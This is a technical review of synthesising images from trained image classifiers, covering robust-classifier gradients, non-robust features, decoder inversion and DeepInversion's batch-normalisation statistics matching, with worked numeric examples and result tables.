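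The resulting ImageNet pictures are recognisable, and their Inception Score was 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real training images. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier scored lower than BigGAN, at 7.5 against 9.22. The ImageNet score is weak evidence of realism, because the FID was much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the Inception network and produce confident predictions. Resolution also affects the score. BigGAN scored only 166.5 at 128 × 128 pixels, and the comparison uses its 256 × 256 images but 224 × 224 images from the robust classifier.

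The same method, with small changes to the objective, also filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into pictures, sharpened small images and turned horses into zebras. Its signal-to-noise ratio in sharpening was 21.53, slightly better than the 21.30 of standard interpolation. The method failed to turn zebras into plausible horses when it used a classifier trained only to tell the two apart, with a limit on the change to each pixel instead of on the total length of the change. That classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so the failed images probably still reflected what it had learned.

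The starting images already contain the colours and rough layout of real photographs, so these results don't show what the gradient can do alone. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise instead and raised a class's log-probability until the network was 90% confident. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and ranked them by robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The images from a network with 0% robust accuracy looked like white noise, and those from one with 43% were also unrecognisable. At 60%, a dog and a horse were recognisable, and at 71%, a deer was too. On ImageNet, the more robust networks produced distinct textures and parts of objects.

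The comparison is not quite equal, because an ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its final image is still mostly the noise the search began with. The most robust networks require a change about as large as the difference between two random images, and for some of them the search needs momentum or added noise to succeed. Even so, the outcome depends heavily on the weights, so neither the search nor the architecture can be the whole cause. Some checkerboards survive robust training. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) mentions them in pictures restyled with the help of robust networks.

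### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the difference by what ordinary training rewards. A classifier gains accuracy from any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$. Its robust usefulness is

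$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

A feature is useful but non-robust if the first quantity is clearly positive and the second is negative.

Suppose images consist of one coarse wave and one fine wave. The coarse wave has a mean strength of +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3 within each class. The fine wave is thirty times weaker, with means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each wave alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the two together 92%. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change the image by a length of 0.5, the coarse wave's usefulness falls to 0.59 and the fine wave's to −2.83, so only the fine wave is non-robust.

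The most accurate linear classifier weights each wave by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 3/9 = 0.33 for the coarse wave and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the fine one. These weights are also the gradient, so gradient ascent changes the fine wave thirty times as fast, although the difference between the classes is thirty times smaller there. Photographs vary little at high frequencies, so a class difference there can receive a large weight in the same way. This offers a reason, besides strides and pooling, why the patterns are so often fine-grained.

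For a slightly simplified version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training in effect replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4}$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the strength of the attack and is very large for weak ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the variances of 9 and 0.01 become 10.9 and 1.11, and the weights become 0.28 and 0.09. The gradient now favours the coarse wave by three to one. Accuracy falls from 92% to 84%, but under the attack of length 0.5 it is 80% instead of 2%.

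### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea indirectly, because real photographs don't come with a list of their features. They changed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog. They then gave the altered picture that label, although it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so all dogs became frogs. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

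| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned only what people see in the shifted set would label every dog a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come from the small change to the pixels, because that is the only systematic link between the pictures and the correct use of the labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

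In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the attack might also slightly strengthen features that people can see, and that a network could learn from them. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean pictures after training on the random-label set, so such features probably account for some of that set's 63.3%. After training on the shifted set, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The shifted set is therefore better evidence, although training on it gives lower accuracy.

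*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objects that the pixel changes may be unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concludes that both experiments are a form of distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that passing on features is their hypothesis. A simpler answer for the shifted set is that its labels follow from the true classes by a fixed rule. They therefore contain no information about the first network, and only the pixel changes can pass on what it learned.

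*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial patterns carry no such knowledge. Nakkiran changed pictures to fool one network while keeping the predictions of ten others correct. The changed pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. In a repeat of the shifted-label experiment, pictures made with Nakkiran's method gave an accuracy of 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features.

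Whether logit maximisation produces patterns specific to one network or patterns that networks share probably depends on how much it changes the image. Crawford and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered pictures also changed the output of four others trained the same way. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, about 64% of the pictures that fooled the first network barely affected the others. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. Logit maximisation makes even larger changes, so it is likely to build up shared patterns. This would explain why other classifiers recognise DeepDream images more often than chance, although Crawford and colleagues started from photographs rather than noise.

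It is less certain how far these patterns should be called "features". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made images that contained mainly a classifier's non-robust features, then trained networks on them using both ordinary classification and methods that learn without labels. In the worst case, accuracy was 31% of that achieved with the original images, compared with 79% for images made from a robust network. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, but ordinary classifiers are trained that way. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated artefacts of the dataset.

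If ordinary classifiers do rely on such patterns, removing them from a synthesised image makes it a less faithful picture of what the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors on explanations hide features that matter to the network, and that an explanation cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network depends on features people cannot see.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

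Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned if following it changes the image features a person would associate with the class. The usual explanation concerns the directions in which real images vary. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) credits Srinivas and colleagues with proving that an ideal classifier's gradient lies along the class-relevant directions exactly when the classifier is robust to changes along the other directions. Training a network to have aligned gradients can also make it more robust, so the link seems to work both ways. The same paper describes evidence that alignment makes networks easier to invert, so robustness may reduce the privacy of the training data.

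Recent methods use robust classifiers for this reason. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find changes to an image that are meaningful to people. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier to guide an image generator, and notes that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. Adversarial training does not rule this out, because the loss under attack also stays the same. Its benefit is therefore guaranteed only for the gradient of the loss, which Santurkar and colleagues followed, and not for the gradient of a single logit.

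### What a decoder can recover from the logits

Robust networks might give better images because their gradients are better or because their logits contain more information. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by generating images without the classifier's gradient. They trained a decoder, a second network that takes a photograph's 1,000 logits and produces a 64 × 64 picture in a single pass. During training, a third network scored each picture on whether it looked natural and fitted the logits.

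The decoder recovered colours, textures, backgrounds and often the object itself, even from the logits of an ordinary ResNet-152. It did better with a robust ResNet-152. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the one from the robust network closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Robust logits therefore seem to contain more visual detail, or to hold it in a form that is easier to decode. Ordinary logits also contain visual detail, even though images optimised against them look like noise.

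Gradient search misses this content because many images give an ordinary network nearly the same internal values. Ilyas and colleagues changed one photograph until an ordinary network's last hidden layer produced similar values for it and a second photograph, but the result still looked more like the first. A decoder has learned from real pictures which of the many candidate images look natural.

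For the same reason, some of the detail in the decoder's pictures may come from the decoder itself. When Teterwak and colleagues returned the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs to the ordinary classifier, it gave the original class only 49.3% of the time, and the robust classifier did so 54% of the time. The decoder also has an easier task than logit maximisation, because it receives all 1,000 logits of a real photograph, whereas logit maximisation specifies only that one logit should be high.

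### What robustness costs

The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was 45% accurate, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured a smaller drop in accuracy, from 94.1% to 87.8%, while accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 rose from 0.7% to 61.6%. Adversarial training should lower accuracy somewhat if ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, as in the example of the two waves.

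Adversarial training also doesn't help someone who wants to know what an existing, ordinarily trained network has learned. It requires labelled training images, and anyone who has those has little need to reconstruct them. Santurkar and colleagues' starting images and Teterwak and colleagues' decoder also require real photographs. Even with the data, retraining produces a different network, whose clearer images may leave out patterns the original relied on.

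## DeepInversion: matching the stored statistics of every layer

The batch-normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained network store running statistics, which are available even to someone who has no photographs to retrain the network with. DeepInversion uses these statistics to make synthetic images that can stand in for the training data. Yin and colleagues compare it throughout with DeepDream, which uses the same loss without the statistics term.

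*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post behind DeepDream, altered photographs to exaggerate whatever a layer of the network had detected in them, so that a cloud slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. It also started from random noise and changed it towards a class such as "banana". This did not work well until neighbouring pixels were required to have similar values, as in photographs. The images could then show what the network associated with a class. Those for "dumbbell" included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one. Yin and colleagues use the version that starts from noise as their baseline.

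### The loss

DeepInversion looks for a batch of images $\hat{x}$, with chosen labels $y$, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_f\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the network gives each image's label a higher probability. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}$ is the image prior, total variation plus the size of the pixel values. DeepDream uses only these two terms. DeepInversion adds statistics matching, with a weight $\alpha_f$:

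$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \bigl\lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{run}} \bigr\rVert_2 + \sum_l \bigl\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\text{run}} \bigr\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the mean and variance of each channel's activations in layer $l$. The targets are the running mean and variance stored in that layer. These are a convenient estimate of the averages over the whole training set, which would strictly be the correct targets.

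Yin and colleagues justify matching only the mean and variance of each channel by assuming that its activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which those two numbers define completely. If that were true, matching both would match the full distribution of each channel taken by itself. The penalty can still be computed without the assumption, but a low penalty then doesn't guarantee that the distributions match. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 3.8 and a stored variance of 6. If half of a synthetic batch's activations in that channel are 1.35 and the other half are 6.25, the penalty is practically zero, although a distribution with only two values is far from Gaussian.

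The norms in the formula are not squared, which affects how strongly each layer influences the image. If a layer has two channels whose means are off by 3 and 4, the norm is 5 and its gradient with respect to the two means is (0.6, 0.8). If the errors shrink to 0.3 and 0.4, the norm falls to 0.5 but the gradient stays the same, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty would shrink tenfold. DeepInversion therefore keeps correcting layers that already match fairly well, and a layer with huge errors does not dominate the others.

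Within a layer, however, channels with large activations count for more. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, avoid this by using the Gaussian assumption directly. Their penalty for one channel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stored Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the synthetic one, with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{(\hat\mu - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2}{2\,\hat\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2} + \ln\hat\sigma - \ln\sigma$$

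If every activation of a channel were ten times larger, for both photographs and synthetic images, this value would not change. In DeepInversion's penalty, the difference in means would be ten times larger and the difference in variances a hundred times larger. Yin and colleagues concede in the notes to their code that their distance is not ideal for matching distributions.

### One channel with numbers

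Consider a single row of pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a filter that compares each pixel with its two neighbours:

$$a_i = -x_{i-1} + 2x_i - x_{i+1}$$

In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of these activations are small. Suppose the stored mean is 0 and the stored variance is 0.04. If gradient ascent produces the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 in the row, the activations alternate between −2 and 2. Their mean is still 0, so the mean adds nothing to the penalty. Their variance is 4, a hundred times the stored value, so the variance adds 4 − 0.04 = 3.96.

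If the contrast between neighbouring pixels is $c$ instead of 1, the activations are $\pm 2c$ and the variance is $4c^2$, so the penalty is $|4c^2 - 0.04|$. It falls as the pattern fades, reaches zero at $c = 0.1$, where the row has as much fine detail as photographs contain, and rises again to 0.04 for a blank row. This is the main difference from the total variation prior, which is lowest for a blank row and so always pushes towards less fine detail.

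Repeated texture changes the statistics of other channels. For example, a deeper channel might have an activation of 10 wherever there is a dog's ear and 0 everywhere else. If ears take up 2% of positions in the training images, the stored mean is 0.2 and the stored variance is 1.96. A synthetic batch with ears at half of its positions has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it incurs penalties of 4.8 for the mean and 23.04 for the variance. Ears beyond the usual 2% would still raise the "dog" logit, but they would also incur a penalty.

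Using cross-entropy instead of the raw logit probably helps too, because its gradient with respect to the class logit shrinks as the network becomes confident. At 99% confidence, this gradient is a hundredth of its maximum size, while the statistics penalty is as strong as before. The search can then remove unnatural patterns with little increase in the cross-entropy.

### Why a single image has more freedom than the batch

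The penalty applies to the batch as a whole. XinDongol (2020) posted a copy of the code for it, which averages each channel over all images and all positions before comparing it with anything. The variance it computes has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} = \underbrace{\text{average variance within an image}}_{\text{across positions}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the image means}}_{\text{across images}}$$

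Take the channel with a stored mean of 3.8 and a stored variance of 6, and a batch of two images. In one image the channel has a mean of 1.8, in the other 5.8, and the variance within each is 2. The batch mean is 3.8 and the batch variance is 2 + 4 = 6, so the penalty is zero. Either image alone would miss the stored mean by 2 and the stored variance by 4.

This freedom has limits. Suppose that in a batch of 152 images, 151 match the statistics and one has a mean of 40 in this channel. The batch mean moves by only 0.24, but the variance rises from 6 to about 14.6. One very noisy image is therefore detectable from the batch statistics, though one that deviates moderately can go undetected.

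A ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels with batch normalisation, and so 53,120 stored means and variances. Matching them all would constrain a single image of 150,528 pixel values tightly, but in a batch of 152 images there are only about 350 conditions per image. Some looseness is necessary because a photograph of a volcano does not have the average statistics of all ImageNet photographs. For the same reason, a batch should contain many classes. In a batch of only dogs, the channel that responds to ears should be far above its stored mean, and the penalty would suppress the ears.

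Yin and colleagues recommend a batch size close to the one used in training, but do not consider it essential. For ImageNet they optimised 1,216 images at a time on eight graphics processors. Their code notes list a batch size of 152, an eighth of that, so each processor probably computed its own penalty from its own 152 images. When XinDongol ran the copied code on 512 images spread over eight processors, it returned eight separate penalties.

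### From noise to a finished batch

The ImageNet procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a label for every image, and fill the images with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Flip the images at random and shift them by fewer than 30 pixels.
3. Run them through the fixed network, recording the mean and variance of each channel as it enters a batch-normalisation layer.
4. Add up the three terms of the loss and backpropagate to the pixels.
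5. Update the pixels with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, and return to step 2.

This takes 20,000 updates for ImageNet. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, Yin and colleagues used 2,000 updates and batches of 256. The penalty weights also differ greatly between the datasets. For example, $\alpha_f$ was 0.01 on ImageNet and ranged from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10. They chose the CIFAR-10 weights by a grid search for the highest student accuracy. If they measured that accuracy on real images, someone without real images could not repeat the search. They warn in their code notes that the optimisation is sensitive to such settings.

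The optimisation is slow. A batch of 1,216 images took two hours on the eight processors, or about 47 seconds of processor time per image. At that rate, 215,000 images take 2,800 processor-hours. A faster scheme optimises images of 112 × 112 pixels for 2,000 steps, enlarges them by repeating each pixel, and continues at 224 × 224 for another 1,000 steps. One processor then makes 84 images in six minutes, about 4 seconds each. This may also reduce the finest noise, because an enlarged image cannot contain a pattern that repeats every two pixels, so such a pattern can develop only in the last 1,000 steps.

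Yin and colleagues also found that limiting pixel values to the range possible in real images improved the accuracy of students trained on the synthesised images.

### What each term contributes

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time and trained a new student on each set of images. The table gives each student's accuracy on real test images. The last row adds a term that the next part explains.

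| Loss used to make the images | VGG-11 teacher, VGG-11 student | VGG-11 teacher, ResNet-18 student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss alone | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| With the image prior (DeepDream) | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| With statistics matching (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| With student–teacher disagreement (Adaptive DeepInversion) | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
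| *The teacher itself* | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Statistics matching adds between 44 and 61 percentage points, far more than anything else. With the classification loss alone, the student scores barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues learned from adversarial changes and shifted labels to classify real pictures with 43.7% accuracy, but it trained on altered photographs, whereas this student trained on noise. Yin and colleagues attribute the student's failure to the drastic change in the input, which disrupts the teacher's activations and makes its output probabilities a poor guide.

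Part of the gain may also come from calibrating the student's own batch-normalisation layers rather than from teaching the student what objects look like. These layers accumulate running statistics from the synthetic images, so a student trained on noise would apply the statistics of noise to real photographs. Images that produce natural statistics in the teacher probably also produce more natural ones in the student.

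With the ResNet-34 teacher, DAFL's unrecognisable images trained a slightly better student than plain DeepInversion's did, and only the adaptive version of DeepInversion outperformed DAFL. The table therefore does not establish that images are useful because they are realistic.

The DeepInversion paper also tested replacing the stored statistics with means and variances computed from a random sample of real training images. With VGG-11 as both teacher and student, a thousand images gave a student accuracy of 84.53%, practically the same as the 84.44% with stored statistics. A hundred images gave 83.64%, ten gave 80.94%, and a single image gave 61.78%, which is still far better than the image prior alone. The adaptive version was even less sensitive to sample size, with 84.28% for one image and 90.52% for a hundred. The targets can therefore be quite rough, and they are specific to batch normalisation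 only in that its layers store them automatically. Someone with a hundred images could compute them for networks without batch normalisation, but the method would then no longer be data-free.

None of these experiments measures each layer's effect separately, but *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the benefit comes from the deepest layers.

### Adaptive DeepInversion

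The loss described so far depends only on the teacher, so it goes on producing the kinds of images it has already produced. Adaptive DeepInversion also takes account of the student while the student is learning. It adds a penalty on agreement between the two networks:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x}) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_T, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_S, M)$$

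Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's class probabilities, and $M$ is their average. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when no class has nonzero probability under both networks.

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 1 if the student gives the same probabilities, 0.85 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.47 if it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The classification loss keeps the teacher's probability for the intended label high. The search therefore favours images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not.

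On CIFAR-10, a new batch joined the training set after every 50 updates of the student. Over 250 passes with the VGG-11 teacher, that makes about a thousand batches, or 256,000 images, five times the size of the real training set. The added term improved accuracy by 6.6 points with the VGG-11 teacher and by 1.8 points with the ResNet-34.

The new images seem more varied. For the ImageNet class "hand-held computer", the adaptive version began to add hands, which the first set of images lacked. In the teacher's feature space, the synthetic images of this class spread out further after each round. They also differed visibly from the nearest real photographs, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the method does not simply reproduce training images.

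However, the term resembles an adversarial attack. An image can satisfy it by showing something the student has yet to learn, such as a hand, or by containing a pattern that only the teacher responds to, like those Nakkiran made. The image prior and the statistics penalty make such patterns harder to produce, and the better student accuracy suggests that the images mostly contain something worth learning. But the term should lower cross-network accuracy almost by definition. According to the code notes, it produces images that suit the original model but not the one used for checking. The cross-network results that Yin and colleagues report are for plain DeepInversion.

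### Do other networks recognise the images?

For these tests, they synthesised ImageNet pictures from a ResNet-50 and showed them to four other classifiers.

| Images | VGG-11 | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-V3 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 80.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| DeepDream | 6.7% | 13.9% | 27.6% | 28.0% |

Statistics matching makes the images less specific to the network they came from. However, the ResNet-18 classifies the synthetic images considerably more accurately than real ImageNet photographs. It gets 69.8% of the real ones right, and would score about 70% on a faithful sample of the training data. Either DeepInversion produces unusually typical examples, with the object large and clear, or the images contain concentrated patterns that ImageNet classifiers share, and this test can't show which.

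VGG-11 recognised the fewest images of both kinds. It downsamples by max pooling alone, while the ResNets also use strided convolutions. The drop fits the idea that similar downsampling inflates agreement between networks, but VGG-11 differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways.

The demonstration in the code notes looks even better, at 98.8% on MobileNet-V2, but that is 83 out of 84 images. By default, the program also draws its labels from only 41 hand-picked classes.

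DeepInversion raised the Inception Score to 60.6, from 6.2 for DeepDream. It also scored higher than three generators trained on real photographs: SAGAN (52.5), SNGAN (35.3) and WGAN-GP (11.6). However, those generators made smaller images, of 128 × 128 pixels, and BigGAN scored about three times as high as DeepInversion. More importantly, a high score doesn't necessarily mean the images are realistic. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) gives a simple example in which the data are numbers from two classes, and a generator that produces only plus and minus infinity outscores the real data.

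The score also does not measure variety within a class. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) notes that a generator with a single good image for each class could get the maximum score. This matters for DeepInversion because its images of a class tend to look alike.

*Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that Adaptive DeepInversion had an FID, a measure of distance from real data, of 84.69 on CIFAR-10, against 29.3 for a WGAN-GP trained on real pictures. The result is poor even though FID ought to favour statistics matching. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which also applied DeepInversion to CIFAR-10, says the images often resemble "dream-like" textures but are still good enough to train a student. It used only about 200 steps per batch, a tenth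 of the original number, which may explain some of the texture.

### Training an ImageNet network without photographs

In the most demanding test, Yin and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for ImageNet classification using only DeepInversion images. After 250 passes, the student reached 73.8% accuracy, against 77.26% for its teacher. They report results for other sources of images only on a shorter schedule of 90 passes.

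They also used synthetic images in pruning, which removes the least important filters from a trained network and then retrains the rest. The table shows both experiments, with the number of images in brackets. MS COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, assembled independently of ImageNet.

| Source of images | New ResNet-50, 90 passes | ResNet-50 with half its filters removed |
|---|---|---|
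| ImageNet photographs | 76.1% (215,000) | 69.8% (100,000) |
| MS COCO photographs | 72.3% (127,000) | 66.0% (127,000) |
| BigGAN | 64.0% (215,000) | 63.0% (100,000) |
| DeepInversion | 68.0% (140,000) | 55.9% (165,000) |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | not reported | 60.7% (215,000) |

The student learned more from photographs of unrelated subjects than from DeepInversion images of the classes it was meant to recognise, even though there were fewer photographs. Anyone who can download some unrelated photographs may therefore not need synthetic images. DeepInversion images were better than BigGAN's for training a new network, although BigGAN's look more realistic by the Inception Score and BigGAN learned from real ImageNet photographs. For pruning, BigGAN's images were better. When Yin and colleagues removed only 20% of the filters, the choice of images mattered much less, and accuracy was 72.0%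 with DeepInversion, 73.3% with the adaptive version and 74.9% with ImageNet photographs.

Later comparisons are less favourable to DeepInversion. Fang and colleagues inverted a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The student reached 61.32% accuracy with Adaptive DeepInversion, compared with 77.10% for the same network trained on real pictures. He and colleagues list the same figure for DeepInversion, probably taken from Fang and colleagues rather than measured again. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, they report 55.98% for DeepInversion, 83.08% for their own method and 84.72% for real photographs. The gap of almost 29 points between DeepInversion and real photographs is far wider than the 3.5 points on the full ImageNet. The two ImageNet experiments used different networks and training schedules, so the results do not contradict each other, but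 the small gap evidently depends on getting many details right.

### Uniform colours and backgrounds

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the colours and backgrounds of their images are too similar, and they offer two explanations. The first is that the images reflect what the classifier has retained. To recognise a bear, it needs the details of the head, but a patch of green is enough for the background. The second is that every image starts from the same kind of Gaussian noise, which may lead the optimisation to similar images. They also noticed that the style of the images changed with the optimisation settings. This suggests that the first explanation is incomplete, because the settings do not affect what the classifier has learned.

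Fang and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10, where the synthetic frogs resembled one another in colour and background. They give a simpler explanation, which is that no term in the loss explicitly rewards variety, so the search can keep returning near-duplicates. Matching the variance doesn't force the images to differ, because the batch variance includes variation from place to place within each image as well as differences between images. In the example with a stored mean of 3.8 and a variance of 6, a batch of identical images satisfies the penalty as long as each image has that mean and variance by itself. Later methods add an explicit term for diversity.

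The plain green background is evidence of what the network has learned only if it comes from the classifier rather than from the noise or the loss. Yin and colleagues did no experiment to decide between these explanations.

### Adding new classes to an old network

A network trained on new classes tends to forget the old ones unless its training data still includes them. Yin and colleagues used 250 DeepInversion images for each old class in place of the original photographs. In one experiment they added 200 bird species to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and in another they added 102 kinds of flowers. The accuracies below are averages over the old and new datasets.

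| Practice material for the old classes | ImageNet and birds | ImageNet and flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None (LwF.MC, an earlier method) | 47.64% | 67.23% |
| DeepDream images | 63.00% | 79.84% |
| DeepInversion images | 67.61% | 80.85% |
| Real photographs, labelled by the old network | 69.12% | 80.71% |

DeepInversion did about as well as real photographs, but on the flowers DeepDream was only a point behind. Images that other classifiers mostly fail to recognise were therefore nearly as good for preserving what this network had learned. Because the network is already trained, the images only have to keep its outputs from drifting, which is much easier than training a new student network.

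When the old and new classes came from the same dataset, as in splits of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the method did no better than LwF.MC and sometimes slightly worse. Yin and colleagues suspected that synthetic images work better when the old classes differ from the new ones, but did not find out why.

Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by dividing its classes into 5, 10 or 20 groups and training a network on one group at a time. With DeepInversion's training method, final accuracy was 18.8%, 10.9% and 5.7% respectively, compared with 16.4%, 8.8% and 4.4% for a network trained without any measure to prevent forgetting. A network trained on all the classes together reached 69.9%.

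The cause was a shortcut. During training, every picture of an old class is synthetic and every picture of a new class is real, so the network can tell old classes from new ones by telling synthetic pictures from real ones. Smith and colleagues checked this by comparing the average features of different sets of pictures after training on the second group. Real pictures of old classes were closer to real pictures of new classes than to synthetic pictures of their own classes. The network then tended to assign real pictures of old classes to new classes.

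This also suggests that the synthetic pictures are not fully realistic, because a network that has to separate them from real ones does so easily, even though they match the stored statistics. The evidence is indirect for DeepInversion, because Smith and colleagues produced their images with a small generator network instead of optimising the pixels, and used the Kullback–Leibler form of the penalty.

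They then changed the training but made the images in the same way. They compared the new classes only with each other, which removed the reward for detecting synthetic pictures, and added a loss term to preserve the features important to the old classes. Accuracy rose to 43.9%, 33.7% and 20.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from how the network used the synthetic images, which contained more information about the old classes than the first results suggested.

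## Which layers' statistics do the work

DeepInversion penalises mismatches in every batch-normalisation layer, from the first, which responds to edges and colours, to the last before the classifier. To measure how much each depth contributes, He et al. matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time. Matching the deepest block alone gave nearly the same student accuracy as matching all the blocks together, while matching the shallow blocks hardly helped.

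### Matching one block at a time

A ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 36 batch-normalisation layers. In each run, He and colleagues applied the penalty to only two of these layers, both in the same block. They made the images with Fang and colleagues' method, in which a generator network produces them and an extra loss term keeps them varied. This method stayed the same in every run, so any difference in the results should come from the choice of statistics. They trained a student on the images and tested it on real CIFAR-10 pictures. They also computed T-FID, a version of FID that uses the teacher's features instead of Inception's.

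He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them in each of its 12 blocks. The transformer uses layer normalisation and stores no statistics, so they computed the statistics from the 50,000 training images.

For both teachers, matching a shallow block barely improved on no matching. As deeper blocks were matched, student accuracy rose steadily and T-FID fell. The trend also held for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, and on ImageNet-100.

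The accuracy gap between training on synthetic pictures and training on real ones is larger for the vision transformer than for the ResNet-34. Without any statistics, Fang and colleagues' method trains a small transformer to 84.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.01% with real pictures. With the ResNet-34 teacher and all its statistics, the student reaches 94.84%, compared with 95.20% with real pictures.

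In a ResNet, the number of channels grows with depth, so their effects are hard to separate. The two matched layers have 64 channels each in the first block and 512 each in the last, so the first block supplies 256 stored statistics and the last supplies 2,048. But the trend is the same in the vision transformer, where every block has a width of 384, so the number of channels can't be the whole explanation.

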